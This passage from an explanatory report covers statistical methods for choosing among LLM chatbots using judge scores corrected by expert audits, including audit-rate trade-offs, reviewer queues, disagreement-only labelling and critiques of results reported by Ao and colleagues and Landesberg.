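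In the March version, Ao and colleagues tested audit delays with the two live models that answered mathematics questions. They tried delays of up to 10 rounds, random delays averaging about 2.3 rounds, and occasional long delays of up to 50 rounds. The procedure chose the right model in all 60 trials, and the median delay to the decision was between 0 and 3 rounds. This is weak evidence for harder comparisons, because the two models were far apart in accuracy. The delays also followed fixed distributions regardless of how many audits the procedure requested, whereas real reviewers fall further behind as more work arrives.

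### When more audits slow the decision

The November version includes an experiment with a real queue. Ao and colleagues submitted outputs in rotation from the same four simulated candidates as in the interval-width test, and audited 40%, 70% or 100% of the outputs at random. One or two auditors worked through a shared queue in order of arrival, taking 1 unit of time for a good output and 5 for a bad one, an average of 2.6.

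This experiment replaced the worst-case intervals with betting intervals, which adapt to the observed scores. An audit counted only once all earlier audits of the same candidate had come back, so quick approvals could not be counted before earlier rejections that took longer. A run ended when the intervals showed that one candidate was within 5 points of the best, or after 20,000 outputs.

The table shows the results when 1.1 outputs arrived per unit of time. The workload column is calculated from the settings, and at 100% the auditors can only just keep up.

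| Auditors | Share audited | Workload as a share of capacity | Runs that reached a decision | Audits pending at the end (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 114% | 165 of 200 | 821 |
| 1 | 70% | 200% | 16 of 200 | 6,976 |
| 1 | 100% | 286% | 0 of 200 | 13,005 |
| 2 | 40% | 57% | 183 of 200 | 2 |
| 2 | 70% | 100% | 200 of 200 | 77 |
| 2 | 100% | 143% | 169 of 200 | 5,177 |

With one auditor, requesting more audits made a decision less likely. When the team sent every output for review, no run finished. At the end, the auditor still had about 13,000 reviews to do, which would have taken almost twice as long as the experiment. Adding a second auditor raised the number of decisions from 0 to 169.

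Too few audits can also hold up a decision. When two auditors checked 40% of outputs, almost no audits were left pending, but 17 of the 200 runs ran out of outputs before the intervals were narrow enough. Auditing everything was wasteful even at a slower arrival rate of 0.6, when two auditors could handle any of the three shares. Auditing 70% and auditing 100% both led to a decision in every run, but auditing 100% cost 31% more.

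Across the twelve combinations of settings, all 1,831 runs that reached a decision chose a candidate within 5 points of the best. That target was fairly easy, because the second-best candidate also met it. Even so, with 70% auditing and two auditors at the slower rate, an average run used about 12,800 outputs and 9,000 audits. Intervals that respond to the data let a run finish, but when candidates are closely matched, they can still require far more expert time than most teams have.

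Delays also cost money. The March version points out that a late verdict itself costs no more than a prompt one, but the November version adds that waiting postpones the decision, and the team may pay for more judging and audits in the meantime. The team also has to pay for any reviews still in the queue when it stops auditing.

A company can check in advance whether audits will overload its reviewers by multiplying the replies judged per hour by the audit rate and the hours each review takes. With 500 replies an hour, an audit rate of 2% and 6 minutes per review, each hour brings one hour of review work, so a single reviewer would have no slack and a few slow cases would start a backlog. Judging fewer replies per hour is usually better than lowering the audit rate, because it relieves the reviewer without increasing the weight on each audited error.

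## Audit rate and the chance of picking the best candidate

A company choosing between chatbots needs to know which one has the highest true average, and it can often find out before it knows any of the averages precisely. The true lead of one chatbot over another splits in the same way as a single average:

true lead = judged lead + difference in average residuals

The judge's scores reveal the judged lead, but the last term takes either audits or an assumption about the judge.

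### Why judge scores alone cannot settle the choice

Ao and colleagues prove this with two candidates. The judge scores half of each candidate's outputs 0 and the other half 1, in random order. The middle columns show the scores an expert would give.

| | Verified outcome when the judge gives 0 | Verified outcome when the judge gives 1 | Average judge score | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong candidate | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
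| Weak candidate | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Suppose candidate 1 is the strong one in one world and the weak one in another, and the judge's scores are distributed like flips of a fair coin in both. A selection rule that uses only these scores therefore picks candidate 1 with the same probability, p, in both worlds. It is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, and one of those is at least ½. So however many scores the rule uses, it does no better than guessing in at least one world. The proof in the November 2026 version of the paper, also by Ao and colleagues, extends this result to rules that use earlier scores to decide which candidate to judge next or when to stop.

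This judge underrates the strong candidate by 10 points and overrates the weak one by 10, so its scores show no difference between them when the real difference is 20 points. Yet it is excellent by the usual measure, with a correlation of 0.97 between its scores and the verified outcomes over both candidates' outputs.

A bias that is equal for all candidates doesn't change their ranking, but a weaker assumption can also be enough to identify the better of two candidates. If the company is sure that the judge's biases towards two chatbots differ by at most 5 points, it can trust any judged lead clearly larger than 5 points. However, it can't verify this assumption from the judge's scores.

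In the March 2026 version, the description of one simulation doesn't match its result. Ao and colleagues report that selecting by judge scores alone, without audits, never found the best of four candidates, and they attribute this to bias that differs between candidates. But the set-up they describe adds the same 0.1 to every candidate's scores before noise and cut-offs. The average judge scores would then be about 0.72, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.46, which would rank the candidates correctly. The simulation presumably used different biases that the paper doesn't give.

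### The PP-LUCB procedure

Ao and colleagues propose a procedure called PP-LUCB (Prediction-Powered Lower and Upper Confidence Bound) for deciding which candidate to test next and when to stop. It combines the weighted correction with an existing method for comparing candidates by the ends of their intervals. The November version works as follows:

1. Take one output from each candidate, judge it, and audit it with a probability equal to the audit floor.
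2. Calculate each candidate's corrected average and its anytime-valid interval.
3. Call the candidate with the highest corrected average the leader. Among the others, call the one whose interval reaches highest the challenger.
4. If the lower end of the leader's interval is above the upper end of every other interval, stop and choose the leader.
5. Otherwise, take a new output from both the leader and the challenger. Judge each one, set and record its audit probability, and make the random draw.
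6. On rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, also take an output from every candidate.
7. Return to step 2.

Suppose three chatbots have these corrected averages, again with invented figures:

| | Corrected average | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| Second chatbot | 0.72 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| Third chatbot | 0.66 | 0.55 to 0.77 |

The first chatbot leads. The challenger is the third, even though its average is the lowest, because the company has tested it so little that its true average could be as high as 0.77. The first chatbot's interval starts at 0.71, which is below 0.77, so the procedure continues and the company next tests more outputs from the first and third chatbots. It tests more from the second only if the top of that chatbot's interval becomes the highest among the rivals, or in one of the occasional rounds in step 6, which ensure that the procedure never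 stops testing any candidate.

The guarantee holds because, with at least 95% probability, every interval contains its candidate's true average at every check. If they all do, and the leader's interval lies entirely above the others, then the leader has the highest true average. The guarantee applies to any audit rule that never goes below the floor and uses only information available before the audit.

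PP-LUCB also assumes that cases keep arriving from an unchanging population. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) points out that many evaluations use a fixed dataset instead. Sampling from such a dataset without replacement changes the remaining pool with every draw, so that paper builds its method for a finite set of questions.

### Why close candidates cost so much

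The procedure can stop only when the half-widths of the leader's and a rival's intervals add up to less than the difference between the two candidates' estimates, which will be close to the true gap. A half-width shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n outputs, so the number of outputs needed to separate two candidates grows as 1/gap².

In the March version, Ao and colleagues prove that the expected cost of PP-LUCB is at most a constant times the following sum, ignoring some slowly growing terms:

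Σ [ log(K/δ) / gap² ] × (1/4 + 1/floor²) × (c_F + ρ × c_Y)

The sum covers every candidate except the best, and each gap is that candidate's distance behind the best. K is the number of candidates and δ is the permitted chance of error. The middle bracket adds the worst-case variances used in the intervals described earlier, and the last bracket is the average cost per judged output. These variances make the bound too pessimistic for planning a budget, but it shows how the cost changes with the gaps.

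If four candidates have true pass rates of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, the values of 1/gap² for the three behind the leader are 100, 25 and 11, and the second-best candidate accounts for 73% of the sum. PP-LUCB saves money by testing the two weaker candidates less. If each candidate needs outputs in proportion to these values, and the leader needs as many as its closest rival, the total is 100 + 100 + 25 + 11 = 236, compared with 400 for testing all four equally.

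Ao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the cost of any procedure with the same guarantee. In their example with bell-shaped scores, this bound also grows as 1/gap², so a different procedure cannot avoid that growth. The November version of their paper drops the upper bound for PP-LUCB from the main text and instead proves that PP-LUCB eventually stops if one candidate is strictly better than all the others.

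If two candidates tie for best, the gap is zero and PP-LUCB will usually never stop. A company can avoid this by accepting any chatbot within, say, 2 points of the best. It also needs narrower intervals than the worst-case ones described earlier.

### The best audit rate on a fixed budget

Many companies have a fixed budget and can't wait for intervals to separate. When the budget runs out, they choose the chatbot with the higher corrected average. The audit rate then affects how likely they are to choose correctly.

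Suppose the company can spend 2,000 cost units on each of two chatbots. A judge call costs 1 unit ($0.01) and an audit costs 20, so the budget is $20 per chatbot. One chatbot is truly 10 points better. Both have predictable variance A = 0.103 and remaining variance R = 0.111, as calculated earlier for the running example. The company has already fitted its calibrated scores.

At an audit rate ρ, the company can judge N = 2,000/(1 + 20ρ) replies from each chatbot. Each corrected average has a variance of (A + R/ρ)/N. If the chatbots answer separate sets of questions, the variances add, and

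chance of a correct choice = Φ( gap / √(2 × (A + R/ρ) / N) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Audit rate | Replies judged per chatbot | Audits per chatbot | Chance of picking the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,667 | 17 | 81% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 93% |
| 10% | 667 | 67 | 95% |
| 23% | 357 | 82 | 96% |
| 50% | 182 | 91 | 95% |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 93% |
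| No judge | 0 | 100 | 94% |

An audit rate of 23% gives the highest chance of picking the best candidate. It is the same as the best rate for estimating a single average, because the rate that makes each average most precise also makes the difference between them most precise. But any rate from 5% to 100% gives nearly the same chance. Below 5% the chance falls quickly, and the 1% figure is only rough because a normal approximation is unreliable with 17 audits.

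The gap between the chatbots affects the chance of a correct choice much more than the audit rate does. At an audit rate of 23%, that chance is 96% for a gap of 10 points, 81% for 5 points and 64% for 2 points. To reach 96%, the company would need 8,000 units per chatbot for a 5-point gap and 50,000 for a 2-point gap. More rivals also make a mistake more likely. With three rivals, each 10 points worse than the best chatbot, and 2,000 units per chatbot, the chance of a correct choice falls from 96% to 90%.

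However, picking the worse of two close candidates does little harm. The expected loss is the gap between them times the chance of choosing wrongly. With two chatbots and a 23% audit rate, this is 0.4 points for a gap of 10, about 1 point for a gap of 5, and never much more than 1 point for any gap. A company that mainly wants a good chatbot can therefore accept a budget far too small to prove which one is best.

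The company could also spend the whole budget on the judge, with 2,000 judged replies per chatbot and no audits. The judge will almost certainly rank the chatbots correctly if it is equally biased towards both, and almost certainly rank them wrongly if it favours the worse one by 15 points. In this example, judge scores alone are more reliable than the best audited design as long as the judge favours the worse chatbot by less than about 7.5 points, but the company can't tell whether that is the case without audits. Audits protect against larger differences in bias, such as the 17.5 points by which the judge favoured the less accurate model in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen.

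### What the March 2026 experiments show

In the March version, Ao and colleagues tested the effect of the audit rate in two experiments. The first used human comparisons from MT-Bench. They used PP-LUCB to find the model with the highest human win rate among six (GPT-4, Claude v1, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three 13-billion-parameter models). GPT-5.2 was the judge, and an audit revealed the stored human verdict.

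The second experiment compared six configurations for handling customer support tickets. Each combined a rule for ordering the queue, a prompt, and a model that assigned each ticket a priority. The verified outcome was a weighted score for correct priorities, simulated response times within a deadline, and avoiding unnecessary escalation to a human specialist. Two configurations with the same model and queue rule but different prompts tied for best at 0.890, so picking either counted as correct.

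| Target audit rate | MT-Bench, correct choices | Ticket queue, correct choices | Cost relative to the lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 75% | 1 |
| 10% | 30% | 80% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 35% | 81% | 2.3–2.5 |
| 50% | 45% | 85% | 5.0–5.4 |

The main problem is that the runs with higher audit rates also had much larger budgets, because every run had the same maximum length. The last column, calculated from the runs' actual audit rates, shows this difference. Experts who review more of the same outputs will improve the choice, so the experiments don't show whether a company with a fixed budget should raise its audit rate.

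For the ticket queue, judging more outputs might have been a better use of the money than raising the audit rate. In a choice between two candidates, a 75% chance of being right corresponds to a gap of 0.67 standard errors. Five times the budget at the same audit rate would widen the gap to 1.5 standard errors and raise the chance to about 93%, compared with 85% at the higher audit rate. This estimate is rough because the experiment had six candidates.

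The MT-Bench results have further problems. The paper reports ten trials at each audit rate, but no number of successes in ten trials gives 35% or 45%. The total number of model calls is consistent with 40 trials, so the error may be in the percentages. With ten trials per rate, the difference between 20% and 45% could easily be chance. A random choice among six models would be right 17% of the time, so the result at the lowest audit rate is close to guessing.

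None of the MT-Bench runs met the stopping rule. Ao and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the judge's bias and the small differences between the top models. Bias alone is an unlikely cause, since the weighted correction removes it on average. A simpler explanation is a lack of data, because a run at the lowest rate had at most about 30 audits across all six models, and each audit counted about 20 times.

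The ticket-queue result is based on more trials, 100 per rate according to the main text and about 85 according to an appendix. Even with 100 trials per rate, the 95% interval for the rise from 75% to 85% runs from about −1 to 21 percentage points. All of these runs also continued to the 500-step limit, which was almost unavoidable because the stopping rule requires a single winner and two configurations were tied.

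The choices between the two tied configurations are also odd. If nothing distinguished them, the procedure should have picked each about equally often, or roughly 40% of the time. It picked the one that the paper counts as the exact answer in only 11% of runs at the lowest audit rate and 2% at the highest. Such a nearly one-sided choice suggests that the data did contain a difference or that the program broke ties in a fixed way, whereas Ao and colleagues attribute the low figures to the lack of any statistical signal that could separate the two.

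In a third experiment, which produced the paper's main result, PP-LUCB chose the best of three ticket classifiers in all 40 trials with a 10% audit rate. The judge's prompt contained the ticket's true priority and a marking scheme almost identical to the formula for accuracy. The judge in the queue experiment also received the true priority, and the one in the mathematics test described earlier received the correct answer. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about judges that have to work out for themselves whether an output is right.

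In the ticket test, the company wouldn't have needed a judge. All three classifiers were about 85% accurate, and the verified outcome subtracted a penalty for long responses, so their scores differed almost entirely because of response length, which a program can count without expert review. One classifier's reported score of 0.284 is also too low for the stated settings, because 85% accuracy and the maximum response length of 200 tokens (pieces of words) should have given at least 0.52.

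The reported 90% reduction in audit costs follows directly from the fixed 10% audit rate. The baseline is auditing every output in the same runs, which would have given more precise estimates. A fairer baseline would be the cheapest method that picks the best candidate as reliably.

The November revision keeps the impossibility proof, the weighted correction and PP-LUCB, with new intervals and the extra rounds in step 6. Its main text omits the accuracy figures for different audit rates and the 40-out-of-40 result. Ao and colleagues now summarise a different MT-Bench experiment, in which a rule that used the judge's scores to plan ahead cost 3% less than one that used only human labels. Most of the new experiments concern labels that can score several candidates at once.

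### Ranking systems from a small set of trusted labels

Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* ranks candidates by calibrating judge scores on a small set of trusted labels and applying that calibration to a much larger set of existing outputs. Most of the saving comes from using one calibration for all candidates.

Sharing a calibration assumes that a given judge score means the same thing for every candidate, which is false in the two-candidate proof. A calibration fitted to both candidates together would turn a judge score of 0 into 0.1 and a score of 1 into 0.9. Both candidates would then average 0.5, hiding the 20-point difference between them. The assumption also failed in practice for one of Landesberg and Narayan's five configurations. Every serious contender therefore needs some audits, even when the calibration is shared.

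### Choosing the best reply to each prompt

A judge can also choose between individual replies. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n replies to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest judge score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four replies from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every reply from 0 to 100. The study used a reference score stored with the dataset as the measure of true quality. Landesberg describes that score as a proxy, so a judge could do well by sharing the reference score's biases.

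The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is the average reference score of the chosen replies. GPT-5's recovery was only 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%), although its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. It picked the best reply for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice.

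Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good replies from every model and others get poor ones, and both the judge and the reference scores reflect this. These differences accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, but they don't help in choosing among replies to the same prompt. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation was 0.27.

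Ties made the choice harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both replies the same score in 67% of same-prompt pairs. In Landesberg's example, four replies have true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the system picks at random and averages about 0.74, even if the judge is very good at telling easy prompts from hard ones.

Landesberg also compared five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

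| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge's overall correlation was higher than its within-prompt correlation, although GPT-5.2 did far better than the others. Newer judges may do better still, but a high overall correlation is weak evidence of that. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful reply to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, even though it was no better at choosing between the original replies.

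Calibration doesn't solve this problem. A calibration that never maps a higher judge score to a lower prediction cannot reverse the order of two replies. Across the five judges, this kind of calibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery (−0.3 points). The weighted correction can't help with individual choices either, because it adjusts a system's average and doesn't change the order of the replies.

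Asking the judge to compare two replies directly can help. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. About 500 of these pairs included a deliberately bad reply, which made the overall figures look better. In a stricter test that compared every pair among four replies and accounted for the extra text, direct comparison did worse than scoring each reply separately.

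The company can also send some prompts to an expert. A small difference between the top two judge scores was a poor guide to which prompts would benefit from expert review. Measures of the judge's uncertainty, such as how much its answers varied across repeated runs, were better, but choosing prompts this way achieved only 26% of the benefit of choosing the ideal ones. For low-stakes uses, Landesberg considers choosing prompts at random a strong alternative.

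To check a judge for best-of-n selection, the company has to audit several replies to the same prompt. With 100 audits, it could check all four replies to 25 prompts. Auditing one reply to each of 100 prompts would measure the overall correlation, but not how well the judge chooses among replies to the same prompt. Even the first design would give only a rough estimate of how often the judge picks the best reply, with a standard error of up to about 10 percentage points.

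## Auditing the cases that separate the candidates

Variance-based allocation assigns experts to the outputs where the judge makes large errors. It is the best way to measure one candidate's average, but a company that only wants to know which candidate is better can skip many of those outputs. If two candidates give the same answer to a question, they are both right or both wrong, so auditing that answer cannot change the difference between them, however uncertain the judge's verdict is.

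Suppose the company is choosing between two programs that send each customer message to a department. The first is right on 70% of messages and the second on 74%. They disagree on 10% of messages, made up of 7% where the second is right and 3% where the first is right. The table shows what it takes to measure the 4-point lead with a standard error of 1 point.

| Design | Messages per program | Expert reviews |
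|---|---|---|
| Different messages, separate reviews | 4,024 | 8,048 |
| Same messages, separate reviews | 984 | 1,968 |
| Same messages, one review serves both | 984 | 984 |
| Same messages, reviews of disagreements only | 984 | 98 |

With different messages, the two variances add up to 0.21 + 0.192 = 0.402. With the same messages, the difference between the programs is +1 on 7% of them, −1 on 3% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.098. The last row skips the 886 messages where the company already knows the difference is 0.

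*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proves that this saving holds whenever a team compares a model with its updated version. Let d be the share of cases on which the two versions disagree and ε the difference in accuracy the team wants to detect. Labelling only the disagreements takes a number of labels proportional to d²/ε², and no method with the same guarantee can do much better. A method that ignores where the versions agree needs a number proportional to d/ε². With d = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these ratios are 100 and 1,000, close to the last two rows of the table. If d is below ε, the team needs no labels, because two versions that disagree on 0.5% of cases, for example, cannot differ in accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

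Because the company audits only the messages the programs disagree on, it learns how much they differ in accuracy but not how accurate either one is. If both programs sent every message they agreed on to the wrong department, the audit results would be the same.

It also requires answers that can match exactly, such as a category or a number, and two chatbots almost never write identical replies. For free text, Ao and colleagues instead adapt the variance-based rule to the difference between two candidates' residuals on the same case. The adapted rule sets the audit probability in proportion to the square root of the expected squared difference. Suppose the judge overrates both chatbots' replies about refunds by 0.3. The ordinary rule would audit these replies heavily, but the two errors cancel in a comparison, so the adapted rule gives them only the audit floor. The floor is still necessary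 because the company needs audits to learn that the errors cancel.

Agreement among judges, by contrast, does not justify skipping a case, because judges share many of their errors. Gao and colleagues simulated a panel whose members all failed on the same 8% of cases, and the intervals they computed from random audits remained valid.

### One expert answer for every candidate

In the last two rows of the table, an expert names the right department once, and that label is used to score both programs. A label can be reused this way if the correct answer doesn't depend on the candidates. But a rating of one chatbot's reply applies only to that reply, and a preference between two replies applies only to that pair.

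Ao and colleagues compare the cost of shared and separate audits in a small example. Two candidates have true pass rates of 60% and 40%, and the judge's scores are uninformative. The company has to rule out both that the first candidate's rate is really 20% and that the second's is really 80%, because either would make the second candidate better.

The quantity h is the information that one audit provides against such a possibility. If the first candidate's true rate is 60%, a pass is 0.6/0.2 = 3 times as likely as it would be at 20%, and a fail is 0.4/0.8 = half as likely. Averaging the logarithms gives

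h = 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 = 0.38

and the second possibility gives the same h. Let c_F be the cost of producing and judging one output. The least cost per unit of information against both possibilities is then

shared label: (2c_F + c_Y)/h

separate audits: 2(c_F + c_Y)/h

Limiting the chance of error to 5% requires about 2.65 units of information against each possibility, or about 7 audits of each candidate. With c_F = 1 and c_Y = 20, the minimum expected cost is about 153 units with shared labels and 291 with separate audits. Sharing labels saves 48%, and the saving approaches half as experts become more expensive. The saving doesn't depend on the judge or on any similarity between the candidates' errors. It grows with the number of candidates. One question answered by four candidates costs 24 units with a shared label and 84 with separate audits.

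### The BANKING77 experiment

BANKING77 is a public dataset of bank customers' questions, each labeled with one of 77 intents (what the customer wants). Ao and colleagues took five questions per intent, 385 in all. Their four candidates were the models Fable 5.1 and Astra, each used with a direct prompt and with a prompt meant to separate similar intents. The accuracies were 86.0% and 86.8% for Fable and 94.8% and 91.4% for Astra. The selection procedure did not have access to these figures.

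All four candidates answered all 385 questions before any labels were collected. They gave the same answer to 338 questions and differed on 47. The researchers compared three ways of choosing which questions to label: uniformly from all 385, uniformly from the 47, or adaptively within the 47. The adaptive method grouped questions by the candidates' answers and confidence scores, and sampled from the group predicted to narrow the undecided comparisons most.

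Each method stopped once it could show that its choice was within 1 percentage point of the best candidate. Each output used 0.01 units of the budget and each label used 1 unit, so producing the 1,540 outputs used 15.4 units. The table gives averages over 400 random orders of revealing the labels. The last column is from a separate set of 77 questions.

| Questions eligible for labelling | Labels | Total cost | Labels, 77-question set |
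|---|---|---|---|
| All (uniform) | 222 | 237 | 50 |
| Disagreements only | 28 | 43 | 6 |
| Disagreements only, adaptive | 24 | 39 | 5 |

Skipping unanimous questions cut the total cost by 82%, and adaptive sampling cut the remaining cost by 9%. Every run ended with an acceptable choice.

Nearly all of the first saving comes from skipping questions on which the candidates agree. A uniform sample of 222 questions contains about 27 of the 47 disputed ones, almost exactly the number of labels the second method used. The other 195 labels don't help separate the candidates. The size of the saving therefore depends mainly on how often the candidates agree, which was 88% of the time here. A company can measure how often its own candidates agree before it pays for any expert labels.

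The four accuracies also depend on having equal numbers of questions for each intent. A bank that receives far more questions about some intents than others would have to weight each intent by its share of questions, and a different candidate could then have the highest accuracy.

### A confidence rule for a fixed set of cases

The anytime-valid intervals described earlier treat outputs as draws from an endless stream. In the BANKING77 test, the company only has to rank the candidates on 385 specific questions, so no uncertainty remains once it has labelled every disputed one. Ao and colleagues use a rule that takes advantage of this.

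Suppose two candidates disagree on 10 questions out of 100, and one of them is right each time. The company labels 6 of the 10 at random, and candidate A is right on all 6. If A were right on only 6 of the 10, the chance of drawing exactly those 6 would be 1/210. If every total from 0 to 10 correct answers for A had been equally likely before labeling, the chance of seeing 6 right out of 6 would be 1/7, which is 30 times as high.

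This ratio is another fair bet. A sceptic who doubts that the total is 6 starts with $1 and now has $30, which is above the $20 needed to reject it at the 5% level. For a total of 7, the stake is only $4.30, so 7 remains possible. A was therefore right on at least 7 of the disputed questions and B on at most 3, which puts A ahead by at least 4 questions. In general, if s of n labelled cases are right, the rule keeps every total m for which

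chance of s right out of n, given m ≥ α/(n + 1)

where α is the permitted chance of error.

When the questions are split into several groups, the rule calculates a range for each candidate in each group and adds the ranges across groups to find the largest lead any rival could have over the chosen candidate. It stops when that lead is within the tolerance. With 385 questions and a tolerance of 1 point, the chosen candidate can be at most three questions behind the best. The team may use earlier labels to decide which group to sample next, but it must define the groups before it collects any labels and sample at random within each one. The permitted errors for all the ranges must add up to no more than 5%.

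Unanimous questions can have an audit probability of zero here because the difference between the candidates on them is exactly zero, so there is nothing to estimate. The weighted correction requires a nonzero audit probability for every question.

### When an expert's verdict covers only one pair

Each human judgment in MT-Bench gives the company information about at most two models. Ao and colleagues used 3,355 published human judgments on six models, choosing their method on 1,316 of them and testing it on the other 2,039. They aimed to find a model whose average score against the other five was within 5 points of the best model's, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

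The best-performing method selected human judgments one at a time. For each pair of models and each level of the judge's score, it calculated how much one more human judgment was likely to reduce the uncertainty in a comparison that was still undecided, then requested a judgment where the expected gain was largest. The researchers also ran this method without the judge's scores. Each judge score used 0.01 units of the budget, and each human judgment used 1 unit.

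| How the method chose the next judgment | Judge scores used | Human judgments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based allocation | Yes | 1,527 | 1,539 |
| Simpler adaptive rule | No | 1,217 | 1,217 |
| Expected narrowing | No | 1,133 | 1,133 |
| Expected narrowing | Yes | 1,087 | 1,098 |

Variance-based allocation cost 40% more than the best method and did worse than both methods that ignored the judge. This is probably because it keeps collecting human judgments wherever the judge is unreliable, even if it is already clear which of the two models being compared is better.

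The judge itself saved only 3.1% (97.5% interval 1.0% to 5.0%). It replaced about 46 human judgments, but scoring the comparisons cost 11 units. At the 1-to-20 price ratio used in this report's other examples, scoring would have cost about 56 units, more than the human judgments it replaced. The judge breaks even when a human judgment costs about 24 times as much as a judge score.

Even the best method on MT-Bench needed more than half of the available judgments, while disagreement-only auditing on BANKING77 needed 7% of the labels. The two tests differ in many ways, including the tolerance and the number of candidates, so shared labels cannot explain the whole gap. But MT-Bench had no large group of cases that the company could rule out without human judgments.

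Ao and colleagues also construct an example in which allocating audits by variance is not the best plan. The average squared residual is 0.8 for one type of question and 0.2 for another, so variance-based allocation would audit the first type twice as often. However, audits of the second type are needed to rule out one of the ways the apparent winner could really be the loser. The cheapest plan therefore audits all of the second type and 86% of the first. In this example, the best plan that never audits the second type more often than the first costs only 4% more.

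### Choosing candidates and audits together

A team with shared labels has two decisions to make for each question: which candidates to run on it, and whether to buy the label after seeing their outputs. Ao and colleagues propose an algorithm that plans both, which they call joint allocation. It starts from a finite list of scenarios. Each scenario is a complete statistical description of the outputs, judge scores and labels that the team might see, and one of them must be true. The algorithm then works as follows:

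1. For each scenario, calculate the cheapest plan that would distinguish it from every scenario with a different winner. The plan specifies how often to run each combination of candidates, and the audit probability for each type of output.
2. Find the scenario that best fits the data so far and follow its plan, with some exploration of other combinations.
3. Run the chosen candidates on a new question, look at their outputs and judge scores, and buy the label with the planned probability.
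4. Update how well each scenario fits. With three scenarios and a 5% chance of error, discard any that makes the data more than 40 times less likely than the best-fitting one does.
5. Stop when all the remaining scenarios have the same winner.

In step 1, the cheapest plan usually audits each type of output either every time or as rarely as the floor allows, depending on whether the information from a label is worth what the label costs. The square-root rule would spread the audits more evenly.

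The researchers prove that the algorithm's expected cost approaches the lowest possible as the permitted chance of error approaches zero. At an ordinary 5% chance of error, a simpler method can do as well. They tested the algorithm on three simulated candidates with true pass rates of 60%, 57% and 54%, setting the cost of an output at 1 unit and a label at 10. The candidates' results were independent in one version of the test and correlated in the other, so that candidates tended to succeed or fail on the same questions. The researchers averaged costs over 1,000 runs.

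| Method | Cost, independent results | Cost, correlated results |
|---|---|---|
| Joint allocation | 4,585 | 2,287 |
| One candidate per question | 5,145 | 5,176 |
| Audits chosen before seeing the outputs | 5,312 | 2,517 |
| All candidates on every question, selective audits | 4,316 | 2,245 |

Sharing labels saved 11% with independent results and 56% with correlated ones. Correlated results are more realistic, because some questions are hard for every model. When candidates share a question, much of the chance variation from which questions were drawn cancels out, as in the second row of the routing table. But the last method, which runs every candidate on every question, saved at least as much as joint allocation in both versions. Joint allocation saved more only when the researchers required a much smaller chance of error.

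Sharing helped most when there were many candidates. In a simulation with 128 candidates, running one per question used about 61,000 units on average, even though 5% of those runs hit a limit before finishing. Joint allocation used about 7,900, and running all the candidates together used 7,800.

### When none of the assumed scenarios is true

The guarantee for joint allocation holds only if the true scenario is on the list. When it was, in a setting with correlated results and a best candidate 4 points ahead, the algorithm chose the wrong candidate in 29 of 1,000 runs. Ao and colleagues then shifted the success probabilities by 2.5 percentage points, in opposite directions for the two types of question, which left every candidate's average and the winner unchanged. The algorithm then chose the wrong candidate in 433 of 1,000 runs, although its permitted error rate was 5%. The stopping rule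 only compares the listed scenarios with one another, so when all of them are slightly wrong, evidence can accumulate for one with the wrong winner.

A company will rarely be able to describe its chatbots' behaviour to within 2.5 points before testing them. The researchers therefore also tested a method that needs no scenarios. For each pair of candidates, it places a bet like the sceptic's, starting with $1, that the first is better than the second. After each shared question, the stake is multiplied by

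1 + b × (Y₁ − Y₂)

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two candidates' verified outcomes and b is the size of the bet. (The method averages 12 bets of different sizes, from 1/2 down to 1/4,096.) When one of three candidates has a stake of $40 against another, the method drops the loser, and it continues until one candidate is left. Questions on which both candidates are right, or both wrong, leave the stake unchanged.

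This method made one wrong choice in 90,000 runs, across 90 settings that included shifts like the one above. It was also slow. With a limit of 20,000 questions, 87% of runs finished, but in the hardest setting only 9 of 1,000 did. When the limit was raised to 1.5 million questions, every run finished and used an average of about 221,000 units.

That average can't be compared directly with the figure for joint allocation, because some of the 90 settings had much smaller gaps between candidates. The test also used more units because it collected a label for every question and checked the stakes only after each batch of 1,000. Even its shortest run used 13,000 units, while joint allocation averaged about 2,200 in the setting where it made 29 errors. More frequent checks would probably narrow the difference, but a company that can't vouch for its scenarios has no safe way to reach the lower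 figure.

### Whether the savings hold elsewhere

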